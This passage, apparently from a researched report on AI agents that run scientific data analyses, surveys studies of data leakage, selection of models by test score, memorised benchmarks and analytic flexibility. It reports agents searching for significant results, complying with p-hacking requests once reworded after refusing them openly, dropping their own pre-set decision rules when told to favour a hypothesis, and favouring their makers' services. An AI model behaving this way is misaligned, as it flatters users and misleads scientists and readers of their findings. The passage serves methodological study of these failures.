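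Luo and colleagues deliberately removed popularity as a factor in their experiment, so it can't show whether a system would choose a dataset or method because it is well known. The best evidence on popularity is about software libraries, the collections of ready-made code that programs use.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 525 programming tasks that didn't specify a library. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks. The models used the numerical library NumPy in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. For handling tables, they used pandas, released in 2010, in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a newer alternative that was gaining users faster. The prompt told the models to use an external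 library, which may have encouraged overuse, but the preferences were similar with other wordings.

Defaulting to an old, widely used library is unlikely to damage much research. Pandas and Polars should calculate the same average, and such a library has fewer undiscovered faults, and more people can check the code. Twist and colleagues count reliability and compatibility among the benefits of these defaults.

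They also asked the models to rank the best programming languages for several projects, then compared the rankings with the code the models wrote. The top recommendation matched the model's most-used language in only 7 of 40 cases. Models often ranked Python low or left it off the list, then wrote the program in Python. Asking a front end which method it recommends may therefore reveal little about which method it will use.

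Commercial ties can also influence a system's choices. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks that needed an outside service, such as cloud storage or an AI tool. Ten of the models came from companies that sell such services or have close ties to one that does. The other three served as a comparison, in case every model prefers popular services. Six of the ten chose their own company's services significantly more often than the comparison models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. Results from Baumann and colleagues suggest that this preference could matter a great deal if a front end picks its maker's own language model to label the texts, although where a file is stored rarely affects a finding.

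For algorithms, popularity is hard to separate from fit, because methods often become popular by working well. In *LLMs as In-Context Meta-Learners for Model and Hyperparameter Selection*, Attia El Hili, Thomas and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 short descriptions of 22 datasets from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. The descriptions included details such as the number of rows, the column types and the metric, but not the data. The model proposed ten algorithms with detailed settings, and the researchers combined the results. They report that its proposals were competitive with those of conventional search, which has to train and compare many models first.

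This gives limited support for letting the system choose, because DeepSeek-R1 could pick from only four families of algorithm, all suited to tables. The paper's example description also includes the contest's name, so the model may have drawn on training data about what worked for past entrants, which it could not do with a hospital's unpublished records.

The evidence about datasets is less direct. *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026) describes a search tool that learned from citations and therefore tended to rank popular datasets too highly. Its developers added a language model to reorder the results, and argue that this partly corrects the problem because the model judges whether a dataset suits the question. However, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models answering multiple-choice questions lean towards more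 popular answers, as measured by Wikipedia views. Neither study tested an agent choosing data for a scientific question.

Human researchers often don't justify their choice of datasets. *FINALLY* (2026) reports that only 8 of the 58 full papers at a 2024 conference on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, explained why their datasets suited the experiment. A front end would do better than most of those papers if it gave the real reason for choosing each dataset.

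### Is the language model at fault, or the system around it?

Whether a poor default choice comes from the language model or the system built around it affects who can fix it. A developer can redesign the system in a week, but has to wait for somebody else to train a better language model. One way to find the source is to put the same language model into different systems and compare their choices.

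*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) reports which kinds of model OpenAI's o3 chose in its first drafts for 22 Kaggle tasks. In an agent called AIDE, 70% of the choices were either gradient-boosted decision trees, which add many small trees together, or convolutional neural networks, which mainly suit images. In a second agent, called AIRA, the four most common kinds made up 68%. Both agents used the same language model, so the narrower choice came from AIDE's design. AIRA's prompts include the model's earlier drafts and instructions to vary its ideas, starting with simple ones and moving to complex ones later.

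Varying its ideas seemed to help AIRA. When the researchers told two versions of it, now running on DeepSeek-R1, to keep their ideas similar, the share of attempts good enough for a contest medal fell by 6.9 and 8.4 percentage points. *FML-bench* (2026) found no link between variety and performance when it compared six agents on 18 research tasks. The two results may be compatible, because forcing an agent to repeat itself is a harsher test than comparing agents that differ naturally. The prompts in *ResearchGym* (2026) strongly encouraged agents to look for many ideas, but the agents' methods for a given task usually turned out to be small variations on one approach under different names.

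Some faults begin in the language model and get worse in the surrounding system. Catal and colleagues found the preference for a company's own services even when they asked for a single piece of code, but in agents that wrote ten files in a row it reached 39.2 percentage points, about twice the highest figure for single pieces. Early choices also tended to carry over into later files that could have used any service. In the strongest case this happened 90.3% of the time, although that figure includes cases where the model would have picked the same service anyway. Similarly, Agent Laboratory chose its metric in the first plan and never reconsidered it.

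Luo and colleagues did not swap models between their two systems, so deciding whether the model or the system design caused each fault is partly a matter of judgement. Post-hoc selection is mainly a design fault, because the developers let the scoring step see the test results. The undisclosed datasets are probably a design fault too. Luo and colleagues blame feedback that rewards quick, high-scoring experiments without enforcing the agreed procedure, and a simple program could check which files the code had loaded. Taking the first items on a list looks more like a tendency of the language model, though shuffling the list or requiring a reason might weaken it. The false conclusions from machine-labelled text come from the labelling model and its prompt, since Baumann and colleagues used no agent.

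Better language models should therefore reduce some of these faults without any change to the systems around them. However, developers can't rely on them to fix post-hoc selection. A stronger model might refuse to choose by test score, but hiding the test results until the end makes that choice impossible with any model.

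## Why can a pipeline that runs without errors report a false accuracy?

Even if the test results stay hidden until the end, test information can reach the model earlier, while the program cleans the data or picks the inputs. This is leakage, which came up briefly with the sepsis question. Unlike a program that tries to read a missing column, a program with leakage contains only valid steps, so it finishes normally and prints a high score that looks like success to someone who reads only the result. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) points out that leakage doesn't necessarily cause any explicit error during training.

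*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into eight types in three groups. The table applies these types to the sepsis question.

| Group | Type | How it could happen with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| No clean split | No test set | The program measures accuracy on the patients it trained on |
| No clean split | Joint preprocessing | It makes extra copies of the rare sepsis cases before splitting, so copies of one case land in both sets |
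| No clean split | Joint feature selection | It picks the blood tests that best separate the sick from the healthy in the whole dataset, then splits |
| No clean split | Duplicates | A record appears twice, once in each set |
| Features the model shouldn't have | Illegitimate features | The inputs include antibiotic orders |
| Test data that don't match the claim | Temporal leakage | It trains on patients from 2024 and tests on patients from 2023 |
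| Test data that don't match the claim | Related samples | Two admissions of one patient land in different sets |
| Test data that don't match the claim | Sampling bias | It drops the borderline cases, then claims to detect sepsis in everyone |

Antibiotic orders are a problem because programmers use them to help label who had sepsis. A model that sees the antibiotic order can score very well by finding the patients whom doctors were already treating for infection. It would be little use for patients whose doctors had not yet suspected anything, who are the ones a warning would help. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a similar study, which predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included drugs for high blood pressure. The model wouldn't have that information about a new patient, and if it did, the prediction would be trivial.

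The same column can be legitimate in another study. A hospital predicting which patients already on antibiotics will need intensive care can use the antibiotic order as a feature. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines leakage relative to the time of prediction, the target population and the intended use. A data file often records none of these, so a front end can't always recognise a leak by inspecting the columns. Kapoor and Narayanan don't divide illegitimate features into subtypes, because judging them requires knowledge of the subject.

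Their third group includes sampling bias, which they acknowledge earlier work didn't count as leakage. They include it because it also makes a model look better than it is. For example, a study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so it tested its model on an easier population than the one it made claims about.

### How much published research has the problem?

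Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields. All 22 reported leakage, in a total of 294 papers across 17 fields. Princeton University's web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* continues the count, which had reached 648 papers in 30 fields at the last update in May 2024.

These counts cover only fields where somebody looked for errors, so they don't measure what share of all research is wrong. One review found errors in 156 of 171 papers on law, while another found them in only 3 of 15 medical papers. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their total as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

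Several papers in leading political science journals claimed that complex models predicted the outbreak of civil war far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. Researchers who checked the code found leakage in every paper they reviewed that made this claim. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, and another had used proxies for the target as inputs. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers alone.

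A case from biology shows what it can take to discover such a problem. *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (Thomas, 2026) describes a model, published in *Nature Communications*, that was trained on 22 million enzymes to predict an enzyme's function from its amino acid sequence. Human researchers built the pipeline without a language-model front end, and they used training, validation and test sets. They then applied the model to 450 enzymes of unknown function and checked three of the predictions in the laboratory.

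Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist, had studied one of the enzymes for over a decade and had already disproved the function that the paper gave it. She looked at the other predictions and found hundreds of errors. Of the results presented as novel, 135 were already in UniProt, a public database of proteins. The model had also predicted that one enzyme in the bacterium *E. coli* makes a substance that *E. coli* doesn't make, and had given 12 different enzymes the same narrow function.

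Thomas calls the 135 known results significant data leakage. Most directly, they show that the discoveries weren't new. They would also have inflated the paper's accuracy if the model had trained on those entries and the authors had counted them as correct predictions. Either way, using three sets didn't prevent the errors, which came to light because someone with the right expertise happened to read the paper. De Crécy-Lagard then had great difficulty publishing her correction.

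Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2025 *Nature* comment, *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science*, that AI could do science more harm than good if researchers lack clear protocols for catching errors. Their earlier essay, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, explains why leaks survive for so long. Researchers who expect great things of a model assume they made a mistake when it does badly, and keep adjusting it. They tend to believe a good score, although a surprisingly good one is a reason to look for a leak. The essay also argues that researchers can avoid the vast majority of these errors if they know what to look for, and that other people can recheck a data analysis far more easily than an experiment on patients.

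That argument assumes that the researchers wrote the pipeline or can read it. A front end removes the need for either.

### How to find a pattern in random numbers

Leakage can produce a high score even when the features have no relation to the outcome. The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, gives an example with 50 samples, split equally between two classes, and 5,000 features filled with random numbers. No model can predict the class better than chance, so the true error rate is 50%.

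The analyst first picks the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the class, then cross-validates a model. Cross-validation divides the samples into parts, trains on all but one part, tests on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been tested on. The model gives each test sample the class of the most similar training sample. The average error is about 3%.

The correlation between a random feature and the class varies around zero with a standard deviation of about

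1 ÷ √(50 − 1) ≈ 0.14

Most features therefore show almost no correlation. But about 2% of random values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations from zero, so about 100 of the 5,000 features correlate with the class at about 0.33 or more, positively or negatively, by chance. These are the features the analyst chose. The analyst calculated the correlations on all 50 samples, including those later used for testing, so the features still seem to work during testing. If the analyst chooses the features again in each round, using only that round's training samples, the error returns to about 50%.

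*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a working program of under 20 lines that reports a false accuracy. The program generates 200 random samples with 10,000 features, selects the 25 features that look best using all the data, and only then splits the data into training and test sets. It reports an accuracy of 76%, where guessing would give 50%. Splitting the data before selecting features would fix the mistake.

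This sort of luck is unlikely to matter much in a hospital dataset with 40 blood tests and 100,000 patients. The danger is greater in genetics, where a study may have thousands of measurements for each of a few dozen people.

### The best of twenty equal models

Trying many models and reporting the best test score also turns luck into apparent accuracy. Suppose a front end builds 20 models that are each right 70% of the time, and tests every one on 100 cases. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one, is

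√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

If the models' scores vary independently, the best of 20 will on average lie about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The expected top score is then

70 + 1.87 × 4.6 ≈ 78.6%

The winning model is no better than the others, so its expected score on 100 new cases is still 70%. By the same approximation, the best of 1,000 models would score roughly 85% on the original cases, and a search system such as ERA can try that many.

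Real models rarely vary independently, because they learn from the same patients and face the same test cases. If the test set happens to contain many easy patients, all 20 models score well together. That raises the whole group without giving any of them a lead over the others. When every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected lead shrinks to

1.87 × 4.6 × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the best model should score about 76%, and with 0.9, about 73%. An easy test set still inflates every model's score in that case, but this error comes from which patients happened to be sampled and would also affect someone who tested a single model.

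*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. Random forests depend on a random starting number, called a seed. Reporting the best of 5 seeds raised the AUROC by 0.012 on average, and the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. Choosing among different algorithms run on the same data raised it by 0.013 whether there were 1, 5 or 11 of them, so the extra algorithms added no measurable gain from chance. The 0.013 is harder to explain, because with one algorithm there is nothing to choose from. It may reflect some other difference between the two procedures.

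### Which leaks inflate the score most?

Roth's main experiment measures different faults on the same scale. Using 2,047 public tabular datasets, each with two possible outcomes, Roth ran a correct analysis and a second one that differed by a single fault, then compared their AUROCs.

| Fault | Average rise in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the inputs with the test rows included | 0.000 |
| Stopping the training when the test score is best | 0.008 |
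| Choosing features with the test rows included, when there is more than one feature per ten rows | 0.018 |
| Replacing each category with its average outcome, test rows included | 0.021 |
| Reporting the best of ten models by test score | 0.040 |
| Copying rare cases before the split, 2,000 rows | 0.069 |
| Copying rare cases before the split, 50 rows | 0.247 |

Rescaling made no difference here, although textbooks often use it as their standard example of leakage. The faults that mattered gave the program access to the outcomes of test cases or to copies of those cases. They did much more harm with small datasets than with large ones. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares five mechanisms in a similar paired design and warns against concluding that preprocessing without outcomes is always safe. Filling in missing values can also do more harm than rescaling if the method uses the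 outcome, because it then puts information about the outcome into the inputs.

Some of the 0.040 gain for the best of ten models is real, because Roth compared the winner with a model picked at random, and some models are better than others. On datasets with 10,000 rows, where luck should matter little, the gain was still 0.039. Roth attributes the gain that remains in large datasets to real differences between the models.

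The figures also leave out some of the worst cases. The experiment contains no antibiotic orders or other illegitimate features, and its random splits can't reveal problems with time. Roth tested for those separately on 14 datasets with real dates, where splitting at random instead of by date raised the AUROC by 0.023 on average.

The reported margin of error can be wrong too. The usual 95% interval, calculated from five rounds of cross-validation, contained the value measured on a large set of withheld data only 55% of the time. The calculation treats the rounds as independent, but they share most of their training data.

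### Do language models write code that leaks?

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test. Agents had to build a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. The main experiment used artificial patients, so the researchers knew exactly which columns leaked. Those columns were the length of stay, the procedures performed, and complications that began after admission, none of which a doctor knows when admitting a patient.

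In one version, the agents were told to maximise the AUROC, with no mention of when the prediction would take place. In the other, they were told to predict at admission and use nothing recorded later. Each model had ten runs per version.

| Model and date of the runs | Leaked, time not stated | Leaked, told to predict at admission |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
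| GPT-4o, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The newer models followed the instruction every time. This is encouraging, but ten clean runs are still compatible with a true leak rate of up to 31%. The August results are less reliable because the full logs are missing. Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak in either version, but the researchers tested it only in a chat session.

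The results in the first column are partly the fault of the request, which didn't tell the agents when the doctor would need the prediction. They therefore broke no explicit rule, and Bao and colleagues call this a misspecified objective. But a scientist who is new to machine learning is likely to write a request like this. A current leading model can evidently apply the rule, yet in ten out of ten runs it neither assumed the rule nor inferred it from the purpose of the task.

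The score is only a weak sign of a leak. On real records from 430,731 hospital admissions, the leaking columns raised the AUROC by just 0.07, while the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms, rose by 0.38. A researcher who saw only the AUROC might mistake the gain for an ordinary improvement.

This behaviour can also occur without a language model. Bao and colleagues ran a simple program that has no language model and adds whichever column most improves the validation score. It chose every leaking column in all ten runs. AutoML has always carried this risk, but a data scientist used to prepare the columns before the search began. A language model could do that job better than a search guided only by scores, because it can interpret what the columns mean. In a small test, an older open model leaked in 3 of 5 runs when the columns had their ordinary names,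 and in all 5 usable runs when the researchers replaced the names with misleading labels or with codes, which are common in hospital databases.

Comparisons between language models and human programmers are indirect. Yang and colleagues built a tool that traces how data move through a program without running it, and found leakage in nearly 30% of over 100,000 public notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. In *ML2B*, Trofimova, Shamina and colleagues (2025) used the same tool on pipelines written by GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-OSS-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It flagged under 10% of the pipelines, and 4% remained after they removed false alarms.

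To make leakage less likely, Trofimova and colleagues required the agents to write separate functions for training and prediction, so that the test data arrived only after training. The notebook authors had no such restriction, and some were writing tutorials or practice exercises. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of a strict format than for a difference in programming skill, and it doesn't show that language models leak less than people. The tool also can't detect leakage from an antibiotic order or from a patient who appears in both the training and test sets, because it has no information about what the data mean.

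*SemPipes* (2026) examines published code from two systems, AIDE and CatDB, and reports that both tend to reproduce kinds of data leakage common in Kaggle code. It attributes this to language models having learned the faulty pattern from that code. The paper gives three examples per system and calls its check superficial, since most benchmarks don't publish the code that agents wrote.

Some leaks are much harder to see. In *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (2026), a coding agent running on Grok 4.5, with access only to the training data, designed new features for predicting how people respond to events. Two of these features were meant to calculate how often people had ignored or repeated something in the past week. But the program grouped dates by calendar week, so for a prediction made on a Wednesday, the feature could include outcomes from Thursday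 and Friday. The features' names referred to history, so a reader who saw only the names would have had no reason to suspect a leak. The researchers found the problem by reading the agent's work and asking it to check itself, and they left both features out of their reported results.

Few of these studies suggest that agents deliberately seek out the test answers. Luo and colleagues, for instance, saw no sign that either of their two systems had trained on the test labels. Most leaks come from using a convenient column or copying a common practice, and a system that selects by score will keep any leak that raises the score.

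### When the language model has already seen the answers

Contamination can make a result look better than it is, even if the code is correct. If the language model was trained on a dataset or on findings from it, splitting the data doesn't create a test set that is new to the whole system.

How much this matters depends on what the language model does. If it predicts outcomes or labels texts itself, it may simply recall the answers. If it only writes a program that trains a new model from scratch, the new model doesn't receive those individual answers, but what the language model has memorized can still influence its choice of features and algorithm towards what worked for earlier researchers on the same data. If a front end reports a link already in the literature, the scientist can't easily tell whether the analysis led to the finding or whether the language model chose an analysis that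 would reproduce it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how much of a benchmark some models have memorized. The researchers gave four publicly available base models (language models before their final training as assistants) a few solved questions and one new question from a benchmark, and let them continue the text. After answering the new question, some models wrote out other questions from the same test set with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, together with the official solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

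The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek lost 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh because a model might have solved some of those questions without remembering them. The new average therefore doesn't measure ERNIE's true ability, but the drop shows that the original ranking can't be trusted.

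Memory can also affect how an agent carries out a task. One task asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to harmonise a piece in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions, it gave the permitted range of all four voices, although only the hidden test contained ranges. In related work that the paper describes, Kimi K3.1 kept applying a remembered rule after researchers had changed the task to contradict it. When a scientist uses a famous dataset, a front end might similarly apply remembered exclusions or definitions from an earlier study even if the scientist wants different ones, although these experiments didn't test scientific data.

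A language model's failure to reproduce test data doesn't rule out that it was trained on that data. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), which found leakage in 57% of the papers it reviewed on language models in computer security, tested whether commercial models had memorised a public collection of software faults. It asked them to complete functions and to reconstruct the notes that programmers had attached to their changes. None of the models succeeded. They may never have seen the collection, or they may have learned from it without being able to repeat it, and the companies don't disclose enough about their training data to tell which. In a controlled version of the experiment, the researchers added growing shares of the test set to a small model's training data, and its F1 score rose almost in proportion.

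## Would another run, model or prompt have reached a different conclusion?

A pipeline with no leakage can still reach a conclusion that other competent analysts would not have drawn from the same data. In a 2018 experiment, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they were, and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) notes that the estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning dark-skinned players had slightly lower odds of a red card, to 2.93, meaning they had almost three times the odds.

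Much of this disagreement came from different but reasonable decisions about what to do with players who had no skin-tone rating, how to treat players in the middle of the scale, and which other facts about the players to adjust for. Analytic flexibility is the range of defensible choices that can lead to different results from the same dataset and question. A scientist who uses a front end faces the same problem, but usually sees only one run and can't tell whether a second would have agreed.

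### Nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the human teams with agents and used three datasets. The first was the red-card data. The second came from a randomised trial, which the agents used to test whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. The third combined decades of American election surveys, which they used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their stated ideology more closely.

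Each agent received the data, the hypothesis and the estimand, so they could not disagree merely because they were estimating different quantities. The agents made all the other choices themselves, including how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which model to fit. They ran on four language models, and each received one of five framings. The first was neutral, the second described the hypothesis as probably false, and the third described it as probably true. The fourth told the agent to look for the strongest case in favour of the hypothesis. The fifth gave the same instruction more forcefully and told the agent not to reveal this aim.

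This produced 4,946 runs. An AI auditor read the full record of each one and rejected those with serious faults, such as invented results or the wrong estimand. It passed 3,303 (67%). The table shows the percentage it rejected.

| Model | Neutral | "Probably false" | "Probably true" | Seek support | Seek support, forcefully | All framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 8% | 3% | 41% | 48% | 18% |
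| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 13% | 17% | 33% | 57% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 21% | 21% | 39% | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 31% | 31% | 82% | 84% | 48% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it was also the auditor. Language models sometimes rate their own work too highly, and this bias may explain part of its lead.

Runs that passed the audit still disagreed, with estimates on the election data ranging from negative to positive. The prompt's framing also changed how often agents declared the hypothesis supported. The difference between the most sceptical and most forceful framings was 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 on the programming trial. The auditor reduced these differences by rejecting many of the more aggressive analyses, but did not eliminate them.

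Describing the hypothesis to the agents as probably true instead of probably false made only a modest difference, so the large gaps show how far a determined user can push the result. An ordinary user's results would probably vary less. Bertran and colleagues report no tests of models newer than these four, which date from 2025.

Their pilot runs also showed contamination, with some agents recalling the published findings on red cards instead of analysing the data. A scientist who compared several such runs might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

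### What changes when nothing changes?

Results can also differ when the prompt and the model stay the same. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), Cui and Alexander asked six models to write a program to analyse 12 years of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The program had to combine the yearly files, identify reappointed people, calculate each department's reappointment rate and test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments.

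The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, and whether the instructions came in one prompt or five. They ran each of 48 combinations ten times, for 480 attempts. The models wrote their code without seeing any output, so they could not select an analysis based on its result.

The estimates still fell into distinct clusters, apparently because of small decisions about preparing the data. For example, how a program sorted tied records could change which appointment counted as a person's first. Programs also differed in whether they kept records with no department name. Some combinations gave different results from run to run even at a temperature of zero, which many users expect to make a model produce identical output each time.

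Most runs, like a human analysis, found no significant relationship. The estimated slope varied in direction and size, and a few single-prompt runs produced a result that a researcher could have reported as significant. This suggests that ordinary variation between runs often leaves the main conclusion unchanged but sometimes changes it. The evidence covers one task and models available in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Agents that inspect their intermediate results might correct some of these differences or add new ones.

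Choosing a different model or prompt to label texts can change a conclusion in the same way, as Baumann and colleagues found.

### Choices missing from the list

Researchers who study analytic flexibility often list the decisions first, then record how each analyst made them. Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE, which instead uses language models to extract decisions from finished programs, then groups the alternatives. Two choices belong to the same decision if a competent analyst could not make both in one program.

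ForkSCOPE found 317 decisions, with 777 options between them, in 204 of the red-card analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the programs of 19 human teams. Bertran and colleagues had described these runs with a list of 11 decisions. ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91% of that list, but 60% of the most common decisions it found were not on the list.

Most of the 317 decisions came up rarely. Only 17 came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and divided them substantially. Of these, the method for calculating standard errors was most strongly associated with the verdict. The same players and referees appear many times in the data, so a program that treats every row as independent can report too small a margin of error and make a weak pattern look significant. Someone who reads only the conclusion would be unlikely to suspect that such a technical setting could have affected it.

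In analyses held back from the fitting, the 17 decisions accounted for only about 26% of the variation in verdicts and 3% of the variation in estimated effect size. The count of 317 is approximate, because repeated runs of the grouping step on identical input gave between 281 and 317.

Written reports leave out some of these decisions. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to reproduce 72 estimates from a 2014 paper on immigration and support for social policy. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5. With the original code, both reproduced essentially all the estimates. With only the written methods, they got the direction and significance right for 69% and 78% of the estimates, but almost never matched the exact numbers. The 2014 paper did not state four choices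 about the sample, including how to handle an income code that meant "no answer". Different choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people.

### How easily does chance produce a finding?

When many analyses are possible, a scientist can run several and report the best one. Suppose there is no real effect, and each of 20 analyses has a 5% chance of producing a significant result by luck. If the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

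1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

So the scientist has a 64% chance of getting something to publish, even if each analysis is sound on its own. With only 14 analyses, the chance is over 50%.

This calculation assumes independent results, such as those from 20 studies that each recruited their own patients. Twenty runs on one dataset are not independent, and neither are the scores of 20 models on one test set. If patients who later developed sepsis had lower sodium in one hospital's records by chance, most reasonable analyses of those records would find the pattern. If all 20 runs carry out the same analysis, they all get the same result, and the chance of at least one false positive stays at 5%.

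Results from real runs are usually partly correlated. If the test statistics follow a bell curve and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive among 20 runs is about 42%. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 15%. Correlation also makes agreement between runs weaker evidence. If all 20 runs find the sodium pattern, they may all be detecting the same chance pattern in the data, so they don't count as 20 separate confirmations.

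Agents can also do worse than the sum suggests, because they can look at one result before choosing the next analysis. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) tested this by asking four agents for one compelling and defensible finding from simulated data in which every true effect was zero. The agents reported a significant result between 54% of the time (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%, compared with 5% for a valid test. These models are much newer than those Bertran and colleagues tested, so better models have evidently not removed the problem.

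The request probably contributed to these high rates, because it let the agent choose which effect to test as well as how to test it. Testing different effects gives more independent chances of a lucky result than running 20 versions of one analysis. A scientist who asks a front end to "find something interesting" in a dataset gives it the same freedom.

A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. It has this meaning only if someone fixed the analysis before looking at the data. For an analysis fixed in advance, a valid test satisfies

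P(p ≤ 0.05) ≤ 0.05 when there is no real effect.

Once an agent has chosen the analysis after inspecting the data, the relevant probability becomes

P(p ≤ 0.05, given that the agent chose this analysis),

which can be much higher. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of an agent studying how a minimum wage affects employment. It might examine teenagers and adults, then report on teenagers because their employment changed more. The code could be correct and the agent need not be trying to deceive anyone, but the p-value would ignore the fact that the data helped to choose the group.

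Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because the set of tests they corrected for also depended on what they had seen in the data.

### Does the agent find what the user hopes for?

A scientist's prompt often reveals the result the scientist wants. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want, could then affect the choice of analysis method, the numbers or how the report describes them.

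Asher and colleagues (2026) examined 640 sessions in which two coding agents reanalysed data from four published political science papers that had reported little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's (2026) summary in *Reporting Under Pressure*, the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When a user openly asked for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But when the user reworded the request to sound like legitimate statistical practice, they complied and searched systematically through alternative analyses. They inflated their estimates more when the research design left them more choices.

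A refusal therefore offers limited protection. It offers none to a scientist who makes the reworded request without realising that it invites a search for favourable results.

Alizadeh and colleagues examined the choice of method separately from the conclusion. They had agents test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy, using survey data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent did 20 runs with a neutral prompt, 20 with a prompt that gave it a strong belief in the hypothesis, and 20 with an instruction to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows in how many runs the agent concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

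| Agent | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

With the neutral prompt, the agents reached verdicts close to those of the 72 human teams, 8 of which had supported the hypothesis. The stated belief changed some of the agents' methods but had no detectable effect on their average estimates or verdicts. The instruction to select results greatly changed Claude Code's verdicts, but the share of its estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 19% to 26%.

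Claude Code reached these verdicts partly by abandoning its own rules. In half the neutral runs, its conclusion cited a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring four of six outcomes to show a significant effect. When it was told to select results, only 2 of its 20 conclusions cited one. Without a rule, it could point to the favourable estimates and call the hypothesis supported.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias in their experiment was in interpretation and that the estimates were largely unaffected. This conclusion depends partly on their measure, which averaged the estimates from all the models an agent fitted. If an agent fitted the same 50 models as before but reported only the most convenient ones, that average would barely change, but readers of the final report would still see a selected set of numbers.

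### Can a belief alone change the result?

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) reach a different answer about stated beliefs, even though one of their four questions used the same immigration surveys. They gave agents opposing beliefs in a short paragraph and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result. Agents with a pro-immigration belief tended to find that immigration increases support for the welfare state, and those with an anti-immigration belief tended to find that it reduces support. The average gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

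The agents still disagreed after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes, although the gap was smaller, so this disagreement must have come from the agents' choices. Similar gaps appeared on questions about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

As far as reviewers could tell, bad statistics do not explain these results. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 final analyses, and the reported gaps come only from those 137. Human reviewers with statistical training checked summaries of 40 analyses, and a majority passed 31 of them.

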